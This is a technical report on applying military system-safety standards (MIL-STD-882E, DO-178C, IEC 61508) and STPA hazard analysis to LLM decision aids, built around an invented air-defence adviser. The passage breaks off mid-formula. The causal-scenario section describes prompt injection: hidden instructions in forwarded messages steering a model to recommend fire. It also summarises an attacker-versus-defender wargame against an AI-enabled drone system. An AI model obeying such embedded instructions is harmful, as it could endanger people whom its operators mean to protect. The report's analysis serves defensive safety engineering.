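# Can Generative Models Satisfy Military System Safety Standards?

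## What the safety standards require and how generative models differ from ordinary software

System safety is the branch of engineering that identifies how a system could accidentally kill, injure or destroy, and reduces those risks before people are exposed to them. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E, sets the rules for the United States military. The first version dates from 1969, according to the document history in GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E CHANGE 1*, and the current one is the 2012 text with changes from September 2023. The standard covers hardware and software in all defence systems, from design to disposal, but contains no guidance on machine learning.

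Generative models, which are trained to produce new text, code or images, are now in use on military computers. The most relevant kind here is the large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. Whether an LLM can be part of a system that has to pass MIL-STD-882E depends on what evidence each step of the process requires and whether that evidence can be produced for a trained model.

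### The vocabulary and the eight elements

The Department of Defense makes its definitions mandatory. A *hazard* is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A *mishap* is an event, or a series of events, that results in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. *Risk* combines the severity of a mishap with the probability that it will happen. *System safety* applies engineering and management to reach acceptable risk within the limits of time, cost and military usefulness. Risk is acceptable when the official with the authority to accept it is "willing to accept [it] without additional mitigation". System safety therefore requires identifying the remaining risk and having that official accept it, not proving that the system is absolutely safe.

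Harm from a weapon can be "unintentional" even when the crew fires deliberately. A missile that destroys the hostile bomber its crew aimed at has caused no mishap. But if the crew fires at a track that turns out to be an airliner, the deaths are unintentional and the event is a mishap. This reading fits DeLuca and Vega's (2024) Pentagon briefing, *MIL-STD-882E*, which ties the 2023 changes to the department's plan for reducing civilian harm.

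The Department of Defense defines software as computer instructions together with computer data, and expressly includes commercial products. The contents of a trained model are data, so an LLM falls under the standard like any other software, whoever built it.

The process has eight elements, usually in this order, though teams often have to go back and repeat some of them:

1. **Document the approach.** The program manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards, who will accept risks, and how they will keep a hazard tracking system, the record that follows each hazard from discovery to acceptance.
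2. **Identify hazards.** Analysts go through the hardware, the software, the interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the surroundings, and enter every hazard in the record.
3. **Assess the risk.** For each hazard they rate severity and probability, and a table turns the pair into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low.
4. **Identify mitigation measures.** They list possible remedies in a fixed order of preference, which starts with designing the hazard out and puts warnings, procedures and training last.
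5. **Reduce the risk.** The program selects measures and builds them in.
6. **Verify and validate.** Engineers show by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection that the measures are in place and that they work.
7. **Accept the risk.** Before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, the proper authority formally accepts the risk that remains.
8. **Manage risk for the rest of the system's life.** After fielding, the program office keeps the record current as software, users, missions and mishap data change.

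The department considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, so it instead grades software partly by how much control it has over the hardware. How thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software depends on its grade.

MIL-STD-882E mostly leaves open how to do the engineering. The services all require it, but *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) points out that it does little to define which remedies go with which level of risk, and proposes borrowing from the car industry's standard. The Pentagon knows the text needs work. DeLuca and Vega report that by October 2024 a technical group had listed 62 gaps in it, and that a revised version F was one of the options. For now, programs that want more detail on software turn to other standards, two of which come up most often.

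### DO-178C and IEC 61508

DO-178C is the aviation industry's guidance for airborne software. RTCA, an American standards body, issued it in December 2011, and companies use it to get approval to install software on an aircraft, an engine or a propeller. Military aircraft programs often adopt it too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American civil regulator, recognises it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. The guidance consists of objectives for each process in the software's life (planning, development, verification, configuration management and so on), activities that meet those objectives, and descriptions of the evidence. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, which runs from A, where failure is catastrophic, to E, where failure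 has no effect on safety. A developer who has met every objective has shown how the team worked and what it checked, but has not established a failure rate for the software.

IEC 61508 is a similar standard for industry in general. In a short guide, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) explains that the standard covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems on which safety depends, such as railway signals, crane load indicators, emergency shutdown in chemical plants and "an information-based decision support tool where erroneous results affect safety". The guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Its safety function is to cut power to the motor and stop the blade within one second if someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more. The standard separately grades how dependable that function must be, using safety integrity levels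 (SILs) from 1 to 4, and higher levels call for more rigorous techniques.

Safety standards assess software by how it was built because software faults are design mistakes. Hardware wears out and breaks at rates that engineers can measure, whereas a software fault gives the same wrong result each time the same conditions recur. Safety engineers call such failures *systematic*. For semiconductors, random hardware failures have to meet numerical targets, while rigorous development processes address systematic failures (Rajaram, 2020). IEC 61508 applies the same process-based approach to software.

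The current edition of IEC 61508 is still the second, published in 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the *IEC 61508-1 ED3* entry in Genorma's standards catalogue, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The first part of the third edition clarifies how artificial intelligence fits into the scope, but adds few requirements of its own and refers readers elsewhere for guidance.

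### Where the military uses language models

As of late 2026, the military uses generative models in two different ways. The one that involves more people is office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal, and Grok and ChatGPT joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's Claude was also meant to be included, until the company and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Staff are to use the military version of ChatGPT for unclassified, document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

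*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) notes that months of security testing came before that approval. Such testing is about protecting data rather than preventing hazards, though office assistants pose few hazards. The lowest category in MIL-STD-882E, "No Safety Impact", covers software that neither controls safety-significant hardware nor provides safety-significant information. Once safety engineers have confirmed that a function belongs there, it needs no further safety analysis. An assistant that drafts travel forms belongs in this category. The same assistant would leave it if a mechanic asked for the torque on a rotor bolt and used the answer, because the exemption depends on how the product is used.

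The other use is decision support for operations, where software such as Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting system, helps staff identify what they are looking at and decide what to strike. Its output directly affects who gets hurt, and the safety process applies in full.

### An invented example: the air-defence adviser

The following system does not exist. It is an invented case, simple enough to follow through every step of the process.

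An air-defence battery is a unit with radars, launchers and a crew that protects an area against aircraft and missiles. In the battery's command post, an LLM receives three kinds of text: summaries of radar tracks (position, speed, height and any reply from the aircraft's transponder), radio reports from other units, and the airspace orders that specify who may fly where and when. It recommends one of three actions: hold, identify further, or engage. The LLM is not connected to the launchers. An operator reads the recommendation and decides, and a conventional fire-control computer carries out the operator's order.

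Each battery gets 2,000 recommendations a year, or five to six a day. Over the system's 10 years in service, that makes 20,000 recommendations per battery and 1,000,000 across all 50 batteries.

The mishap is the engagement of a friendly or civil aircraft.

An LLM is attractive for this job because people phrase radio reports in their own way and airspace orders contain pages of exceptions, and conventional programs handle such text badly. But the way the model works, which lets it handle wording that no programmer foresaw, also causes most of the difficulty in meeting the standards.

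### How a language model produces its output

An LLM is a very large mathematical function. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the function computes. A training program sets the weights, rather than an engineer choosing each one. It adjusts them over a huge quantity of text until the function is good at predicting which piece of text comes next. Further training then steers the function towards the kind of answers its developers want. After that, the weights can stay fixed, and using the model does not change them.

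The pieces of text are *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, describes one step of text generation. The software first assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model receives for this call: standing instructions, retrieved documents, earlier messages and the new request. The model uses the context to compute a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. A component called the decoder picks one token, the software adds it to the context, and the step repeats until the answer is complete.

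The usual conversion is the softmax formula. If token *i* has the score *z_i*, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the *temperature*, is a setting that the operator of the software chooses. Suppose that in the air-defence post only three tokens are in play, with scores of 2 for "hold", 1 for "identify" and 0 for "engage". At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and under 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the top score, and at a setting of exactly zero the software skips the formula and takes that token every time.

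Picking a token at random, in proportion to these probabilities, is called *sampling*. It makes a chatbot's prose less monotonous. In a command post, the model would recommend engaging one aircraft in eleven, even if all eleven had exactly this radar picture and these reports.

### Three things that people call "probabilistic"

Safety engineers sometimes dismiss LLMs, arguing that the models are probabilistic and that safety-critical software has to be deterministic. This objection treats three separate issues as one, and two of them have engineering solutions.

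**Random sampling** is the easiest source of variation to remove. Setting the temperature to zero eliminates it. A program can also keep sampling and still give repeatable answers, because the "random" numbers come from an algorithm that always produces the same series from the same starting value (the *seed*). Hydari and Iqbal express this in two formulas. Without a fixed seed, the output *Y* is a draw from a distribution, Y ~ D(P(· | S)), where *P* is the model's probabilities, *S* is the state that the context comes from, and *D* is the decoder. Fixing the state *R* of the random number generator, along with the weights, the context and the numerical environment, makes the output an ordinary function, Y = D(P(· | S), R).

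**Numerical variation** remains when the "numerical environment" in that last condition is not fixed. Users who set the temperature to zero on a commercial service still get varying answers, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also warns that zero temperature and a fixed seed are not enough. Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the same effect in the number formats that LLMs use, and finds that higher precision reduces it without guaranteeing that it disappears.

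Rounding would still give the same answer twice if the additions always ran in the same order, but on a shared server the order varies. The server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes how the hardware splits up its sums. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this as the main cause of the variation. One user's request can therefore change the last digits of another user's scores. This usually doesn't affect the answer. When two tokens are almost tied, though, the tiny difference changes which one is chosen, and the two answers may differ from that token on.

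The lab also showed how to stop this variation. *The Unseen Variable* recounts a test in which the lab sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After the lab rewrote the arithmetic so that the batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix makes the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the slowdown at 61.5% for the lab's version and about 34% on average for LMSYS's own serving software. A battery that needs five or six recommendations a day could easily tolerate this, unless the answer has to come within a second or two. A command post could also run the model on its own computer, one request at a time, so that no other users' requests would be in the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact repeatability "a *tractable engineering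 problem* rather than a fundamental limit".

A program that does all this and also puts the weights, settings and surrounding prompts under configuration control has what this report calls a *frozen model*. A frozen model gives the same answer every time it runs with the same context.

A frozen model still has **learned behaviour that nobody specified**, which causes most of the difficulty in meeting the standards. To protect a friendly helicopter with a conventional program, someone writes a requirement that the program recommend hold if the transponder gives a valid friendly reply. A programmer implements it in a few lines of code, a reviewer compares the lines with the requirement, and a tester tries a valid reply and an invalid one. Each behaviour can be traced to a line of code, and each line has a reason. The LLM may also recommend hold in this situation, perhaps very reliably, but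 no specific line of code produces that behaviour. It comes from billions of weights, which training adjusted to fit text that mostly had nothing to do with air defence.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with the rules for AI, argues that trained systems differ from ordinary software because the training process and the weights take the place of source code, and the requirements document specifies neither. It quotes CoDANN II, a report on design assurance for neural networks, which says that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also argues that engineers cannot confirm unambiguous behaviour by repeating a test when the output is non-deterministic by design. This second argument is weaker because it concerns sampling and numerical variation, and a frozen model passes a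 repeated test. The first argument applies whether or not the outputs repeat.

In some ways determinism makes the difficulty plainer. Suppose a phrase in a radio report, such as "rotary, no squawk, heading home", happens to push the score for "engage" above the score for "hold". With sampling on, the model would give the wrong recommendation some of the time, but the frozen model gives it every time, in all 50 batteries, for as long as it is in service. This is a systematic failure as IEC 61508 uses the term. Switching off the randomness lets investigators reproduce the failure afterwards, but it doesn't help anyone find it beforehand.

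Ordinary software also has bugs that make it do things nobody specified. The IEC concedes in its guide that the complexity of some systems makes it "impossible in practice" to determine every failure mode or to test all possible behaviour, and people certify such systems anyway. But conventional code gives an engineer better grounds for trusting the cases that no one tested. The engineer can read the program, see that a branch depends only on height, test on either side of the threshold, and infer the rest with some confidence. The LLM has no such branches to read. Two reports that mean the same to any soldier are different inputs to the model, and a correct answer to one is only modest evidence that the other will be answered correctly. There are also far too many possible inputs to test them all. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences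 of only 20 tokens, whereas the whole air-defence fleet will only ever ask for 1,000,000 recommendations.

An engineer can still measure a frozen model by running it on a large sample of realistic cases and counting the errors. This gives real and often quite good evidence of how the model performed on those cases. But DO-178C and IEC 61508 mostly call for evidence of how people specified, designed and checked the behaviour, and nobody did this for the behaviour encoded in an LLM's weights.

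## Listing the hazards of a system that contains a language model

An LLM initially complicates hazard identification less than the other seven elements of MIL-STD-882E, because engineers can identify hazards without inspecting the model's weights. It is harder to list the causes of each hazard and decide whether the list is complete enough.

### The analyses in order

The Department of Defense requires hazard identification, but a contractor has to perform only the analyses, or "tasks", that the contract names. A program office buying the air-defence adviser would want at least five of these tasks.

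The contractor first draws up the preliminary hazard list (Task 201), while the program is still comparing possible solutions. It reads mishap reports, hazard records and lessons learned from similar systems, then lists each potential hazard with its *causal factors*, the mechanisms that could trigger it. LLMs have little such history in air defence. The closest precedent is a Naval Postgraduate School project that predates the military use of LLMs. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) studied AI decision aids for air and missile defence. The hazards they identified included an attack on non-hostiles, which they traced to the training data, and crews not trusting the aid.

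In the functional hazard analysis (Task 208), analysts work out what happens if each system function is lost, works badly, or acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order. If the air-defence adviser gives no recommendation, the crew relies on its own judgement, but a wrong recommendation may lead the crew to fire on a friendly aircraft. The department also wants each software function mapped to the lowest level of the design, such as a module or a use case. An LLM uses the same weights to read radio reports and apply airspace orders, so analysts have to map these functions to use cases rather than modules.

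The system hazard analysis (Task 205) covers the whole design, including the interfaces and the operator, who is modelled as a component with inputs and outputs. Analysts use it to look for events that depend on each other. For example, if the operator checks the recommendation against the same out-of-date airspace order that the LLM received, the check will confirm the mistake. In the system-of-systems analysis (Task 209), analysts look for hazards that exist only because separate systems work together. For example, a neighbouring unit might start using an abbreviation that its own crews understand but the LLM does not.

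The operating and support hazard analysis (Task 206) deals with procedures, training and human error. It would cover who loads the new airspace order each morning and how several hundred correct recommendations in a row affect the crew's habits.

A contractor can do all five for a system with an LLM in it. The department does not prescribe a technique, and contractors may propose their own if the program manager approves. The choice matters a great deal here.

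### Harm with nothing broken

The older techniques trace hazards to component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the ways each component can fail and works out the effects on the system. In fault tree analysis, the engineer starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Both suit components such as pumps and relays. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that these techniques assume that components act the same in isolation as in the whole system and that accidents happen because components fail.

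Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy accident in which the pilot followed his instructions and the software did what its designers had intended. During a planned test, the pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed.

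The Mars Polar Lander was lost in a similar way. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors registered the vibration as a touchdown, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The software lacked a requirement that would have prevented the shutdown. According to *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), the safety assessment missed this gap because it relied on failure-based methods.

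An LLM can cause harm in the same way. An FMEA of the air-defence adviser would have a line for the computer (loses power), a line for the network (drops a message) and a line for the LLM, which would probably read "gives wrong recommendation". That line is correct but too broad to be useful, because it covers both a misread abbreviation and an out-of-date order. Nothing has broken in either case, because the frozen model still computes the same function as when it passed its tests. Analysts can stretch the method by counting things like poor training data as failure modes, as Cruz and colleagues did. They identified sensible hazards, but an FMEA has no procedure for finding such entries, so analysts have to think of them on their own.

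### STPA, from losses to unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with how a system is controlled rather than how it fails. Its developers report that in every comparison it found all the causes that the older techniques found, plus others, often involving software. Their claim deserves some caution because they are judging their own method, but the two accidents above show why it is plausible. Few teams that build machine-learning products use STPA or any other method of anticipating hazards, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025).

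The analysis begins with the **losses** that the system must not cause. For the air-defence adviser, the loss is the death of people aboard a friendly or civil aircraft, which MIL-STD-882E would call a mishap. The analysis then identifies the **hazards**, which VTT, a Finnish research institute, defines as states that precede a loss and that designers can control or eliminate. Here the hazard is that the battery treats a friendly or civil aircraft as hostile.

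Analysts then draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller sends control actions downwards and receives feedback. Thomas (2024) divides a controller into a *process model*, its current beliefs about the thing it controls, and a *control algorithm*, which picks an action given those beliefs. In the command post, the operator controls the fire-control computer, which controls the launchers. The LLM influences the operator through its recommendations, and both receive the tracks, reports and orders. An engineer can look up what a conventional program has stored about a track, but an LLM has no such record, only intermediate numbers between the context and the answer.

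The next step is to list the **unsafe control actions**. Thomas (2013) gives four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and applying them to the adviser produces entries like these:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The LLM does not recommend "hold" for a friendly helicopter that the crew already suspects |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The LLM recommends "engage" for a friendly helicopter |
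| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The LLM recommends "engage" before the transponder reply has arrived |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | "Engage" stays on the screen after a new report has identified the helicopter |

### What STPA has produced for systems with language models

*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) applies STPA to a natural language processing system at the Aerospace Corporation. The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, then turned to LLMs. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) analyses a system that would answer staff officers' questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. It defines the loss as a planning decision based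 on faulty information and the hazard as a wrong answer.

Schulker listed 17 unsafe control actions. Only four belong to the LLM itself: it gives a non-factual answer, answers too late, does not answer, or reveals something it should not. Seven belong to the software that searches the orders for relevant passages, and the other six belong to the interfaces, the system as a whole, and the person who is supposed to check the output. A team that tested only the LLM would miss most of the list. Schulker also compared the 17 actions with the measurements available for LLMs in January 2024. Some of those measurements were unrelated to the losses, and the research literature contained no way to measure the information-security risks. Many more tests exist now, but the comparison is still a good way to check whether a benchmark score is evidence about a hazard.

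A more recent case study, *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025), comes from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Charnetzki and Pomales, who were supporting the Pentagon's office for developmental testing, analysed an LLM that retrieves documents and answers questions from them (*retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG) for a fictional intelligence analyst. They reduced the hazards to six scenarios. AI specialists would rate each one's likelihood on technical grounds, and people who knew the mission would rate its impact, so that the program could decide what to test first.

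| Scenario | Technical risk | Mission impact | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor output goes undetected | High | High | Trials with users; correctness of answers; quality of retrieval; benchmarks |
| Malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate | Red teaming (testers play the attacker); benchmarks |
| User relies too much or too little on the system | Moderate | Moderate | Trials with users that measure trust |
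| User cannot correct poor output | Low | High | Trials of overrides and fallbacks |
| User engages in unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | Red teaming |
| Harmless request produces unacceptable content | Low | Low | Red teaming; benchmarks |

Testers evaluate the top scenario at four levels, depending on their access. With access only to the finished system, they can observe whether users notice bad answers. With the system's answers and an answer key written by experts, they can score correctness. With access to the retrieval component, they can measure *context recall* (how much of the relevant material the search found) and *faithfulness* (whether the answer is supported by that material). At the lowest level, they compare candidate models on public benchmarks.

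Charnetzki and Pomales report no test results, and their ratings apply to a fictional analyst. The hazard that a user cannot correct a poor output would rank higher in the command post, because the crew may have only seconds to do so. The useful part of their work is the process for getting from a scenario to a test, which MIL-STD-882E requires but does not spell out for software of this kind.

### Causal scenarios for one wrong recommendation

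The last step of STPA is to ask why an unsafe control action would happen. In the second row of the air-defence table, for example, the LLM recommends "engage" for a friendly helicopter returning to base. Thomas sorts the possible causes into four classes by where in the control loop things go wrong. In trials, he found that this made the analysis more repeatable and often caught flaws nobody knew about, though it takes longer to teach.

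In the first class, the LLM receives correct information and still gives the wrong recommendation. It may **invent a fact**, such as a closure of the helicopter's corridor that appears nowhere in the order. Boulanin (2025) writes in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* that generative systems do this frequently and that there are no robust methods for estimating how often. He argues this without reporting measurements, and models have improved since April 2025. Invented facts remain possible, however, because an LLM produces likely text and has no separate step that checks it against the order. The LLM may also **leave something out**. If page 14 of the order has an exception for returning helicopters and the recommendation ignores it, the operator sees a fluent explanation with no sign that anything is missing. Charnetzki and Pomales list incomplete and overly certain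 output among the hazards of such systems.

The second class of hazard is bad input. The search software may supply a **stale document**, such as yesterday's airspace order, which does not yet contain the corridor. Schulker's safety constraints include curating the documents for this reason, and Charnetzki and Pomales would have planners ask early whether the system's data contradict each other. The input may also contain **hidden instructions**. An LLM receives the developer's instructions and the material they apply to as one stretch of text, and nothing strictly separates the two. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, list this as a weakness that conventional systems do not have. Adversaries can exploit it, but an accident could have the same effect. For example, someone might forward a message from last week's exercise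 that tells its readers to treat all traffic from the north as hostile. Walsh and colleagues note that attacks and accidents arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent.

In the third class, the LLM's recommendation is correct but is cut off or altered before it reaches the operator. For example, the LLM might write "Engage only if the reply fails; otherwise hold", but the display software shows only "Engage". In the fourth, the operator receives the correct recommendation but does something else, perhaps because the crew ignores the LLM after its earlier mistakes. Both classes lead to the hazard without an unsafe recommendation, so analysts who look only at wrong answers miss them.

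The operator is also a controller, and the order to fire needs its own analysis. In that analysis, the LLM's wrong recommendation is an input, and the cause to look for is **over-reliance**, where the operator has the radar picture but follows the advice anyway. Charnetzki and Pomales rated over-reliance as moderate on both scales. In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar (2025) applied STPA to LLMs that do a very different job, helping engineers, and also found key risks in the interaction between person and model. Neither analysis measures how often people follow wrong advice, which requires experiments with operators.

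A finished scenario for the hazard record might read: "The LLM recommends 'engage' for a returning friendly helicopter because the search software supplied an expired airspace order. The operator consults the same order and agrees." Every component in this scenario works. Engineers can turn it directly into a test by loading an expired order, replaying the helicopter's track, and checking what the system recommends and whether the operator notices the error.

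### When to call the list complete

Charnetzki and Pomales found that writing a sufficiently complete list of hazards from scratch is very difficult and time-consuming, even for experts. When the input is free text, the list of causes has no natural end.

Part of the list can still be complete. The adviser can make three recommendations, and each can be unsafe in four ways, which makes twelve combinations. Analysts can go through all twelve for friendly, civil and hostile aircraft in an afternoon. Free-text input doesn't change the count, because it depends on the LLM's output, which is restricted to the three recommendations. If the LLM wrote its own orders to the launchers in free text, the analysts couldn't complete this part of the list either.

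The causes are harder to list completely. Thomas's four classes leave few gaps at the top level, since a fault has to lie in the decision, the input, the transmission of the output, or what happens afterwards. But within the first class, the engineer has to explain why the LLM would decide wrongly on correct information. An LLM has no code branches for the engineer to read, so the engineer can only list the kinds of reason that people have seen so far.

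An exercise by Walsh and colleagues gives some idea of how large the gap is. One team used a security version of STPA to defend a drone surveillance system with an AI agent in it, and a second team, with incomplete knowledge of the system, used the same theory to plan attacks. The teams named the same four losses, but the defenders missed one hazard on the attackers' list. Of the attackers' 21 scenarios, 20 were relevant to the system, and the defenders had not anticipated 11. The organisers judged that ten would have succeeded at least partly.

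So the analysis found nearly all the losses and hazards, but only about half of the ways they could be caused. This was a single exercise with 21 scenarios, so the defenders' true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 68%. Attackers also look for what defenders overlook, so accidental causes might be easier to anticipate. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt any contractor who claims to have listed every cause after one team's analysis.

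MIL-STD-882E requires a systematic process and formal acceptance of the risk from *known* hazards, not a complete list. For the air-defence adviser, the analysts could reasonably claim that they covered every combination of recommendation and aircraft type, looked for causes in all four classes, and had a second team search independently until it stopped finding relevant new causes. The record should also have a permanent entry for the LLM giving a wrong recommendation for a reason that nobody has foreseen. This entry makes clear that the list of causes is open, and it requires the designers to include some protection that works whatever the reason is.

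### Whether a strike on the wrong target is a mishap

All of this assumes that the safety process covers shooting down a friendly helicopter. It may not, because the crew meant to fire and a mishap has to be unintentional.

On a strict reading of the Department of Defense's definitions, the safety process covers a missile that explodes in its launcher, but target identification is a matter for commanders and lawyers. The department defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an "unplanned event", and an engagement is planned. Its definition of a mishap covers planned events only when they harm the environment, which suggests that the drafters deliberately left out other harm from planned events.

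The text better supports the wider reading, which counts a mistaken engagement as a mishap because nobody intended the deaths. Nobody planned that event either, since the plan was to shoot down a hostile aircraft. Under the strict reading, the air-defence adviser's hazard record would also omit the worst thing the adviser can do, which would be odd for a decision aid.

The department issued Change 1 to the standard on 27 September 2023. It moved the text towards the wider reading but did not settle the matter. Hales (2023) describes the additions in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. The foreword now includes "mitigating risk of civilian harm" among the department's commitments. A new definition of civilian harm covers civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects from military operations, whether or not anyone made a mistake. The paragraph on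 documenting the approach now gives civilian-harm requirements as an example of those a program has to identify and pass on to its suppliers. Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap.

The change came from an item in a 2022 action plan that called for features such as the ability to render a weapon safe, abort it after launch and adjust its explosive yield. These features all concern the weapon rather than the choice of target. The plan addressed target misidentification under a separate objective.

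In December 2023 the department then issued an instruction on civilian harm. By October 2024, DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, were presenting a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and engineering support for identifying targets, including AI tools, as parts of the same effort. The policy later lost the support of senior leaders, and in March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon was preparing to close the centre and the related policy office. The wording in MIL-STD-882E remains in place, since Change 1 is still the current edition.

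A program can state in its plan, at the first element of the process, that engaging a friendly or civil aircraft counts as a mishap, even if the definition hasn't changed. It can then rate and track that mishap like any other.

### The Minab strike

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven, made by the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

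Neither the cause nor any role of an LLM has been publicly established. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

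If the press accounts are right and nobody meant to hit a school, the strike was a planned event outside the safety process under the strict reading, and a mishap of the highest severity under the wider one. Each of the three reported causes would fit in an STPA. Outdated intelligence is bad input to a controller, an ignored warning is correct input followed by a wrong decision, and over-reliance belongs in the analysis of the person who gives the order. All three can also happen in a targeting system without an LLM.

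## Estimating how likely a mishap is

Once a hazard is recorded, analysts rate how severe the resulting mishap could be and how probable it is. For the air-defence adviser, probability is much harder to rate than severity, because the program would want to show that the mishap is very rare, and measuring rare events takes an enormous number of trials.

### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

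The Department of Defense sorts mishaps into four severity categories. A mishap belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the harms listed for that category.

| Severity | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant damage | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant damage | $1 million to $10 million |
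| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible moderate damage | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal damage | Under $100,000 |

Shooting down a friendly or civil aircraft could kill people, so the mishap is Catastrophic. One death is enough for that category, so shooting down a helicopter with a crew of two is rated the same as shooting down an airliner with 200 passengers.

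Mishap probability has six levels. The mandatory text defines each level in words, once for a single item and once for the fleet, and an appendix adds example numbers.

| Probability | In the life of one item | Across the fleet | Example figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often | Happens continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
| B Probable | Several times | Frequently | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
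| C Occasional | Likely at some time | Several times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it won't happen | Unlikely, but possible | Under 1 in 1 million |
| F Eliminated | Impossible | Impossible | None |

Level F is only for hazards that no longer exist. No amount of training, warnings or doctrine can earn it. The matrix then combines the two ratings:

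| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The best risk rating the adviser can get for a Catastrophic mishap is Medium, and only if the program shows that the mishap is Improbable. The department generally prefers representative numerical data to qualitative judgement where such data exist. It sets the limit for Improbable at one in a million. The program chooses what to count, such as the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours or years of service, and has to record its choice.

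### How many trials without a failure

The dangerous error is for the LLM to recommend "engage" for a friendly or civil aircraft. This should happen more often than the mishap it can cause, since the operator or an interlock may still stop the engagement. Tests of the LLM can measure how often it makes the error, but not how often a mishap follows.

It may seem odd to speak of a frozen model's probability of error. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, explains where the probability comes from. The model is always right or always wrong on a given input, but which inputs turn up is a matter of chance. Its probability of failure is

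p = Σ_x 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

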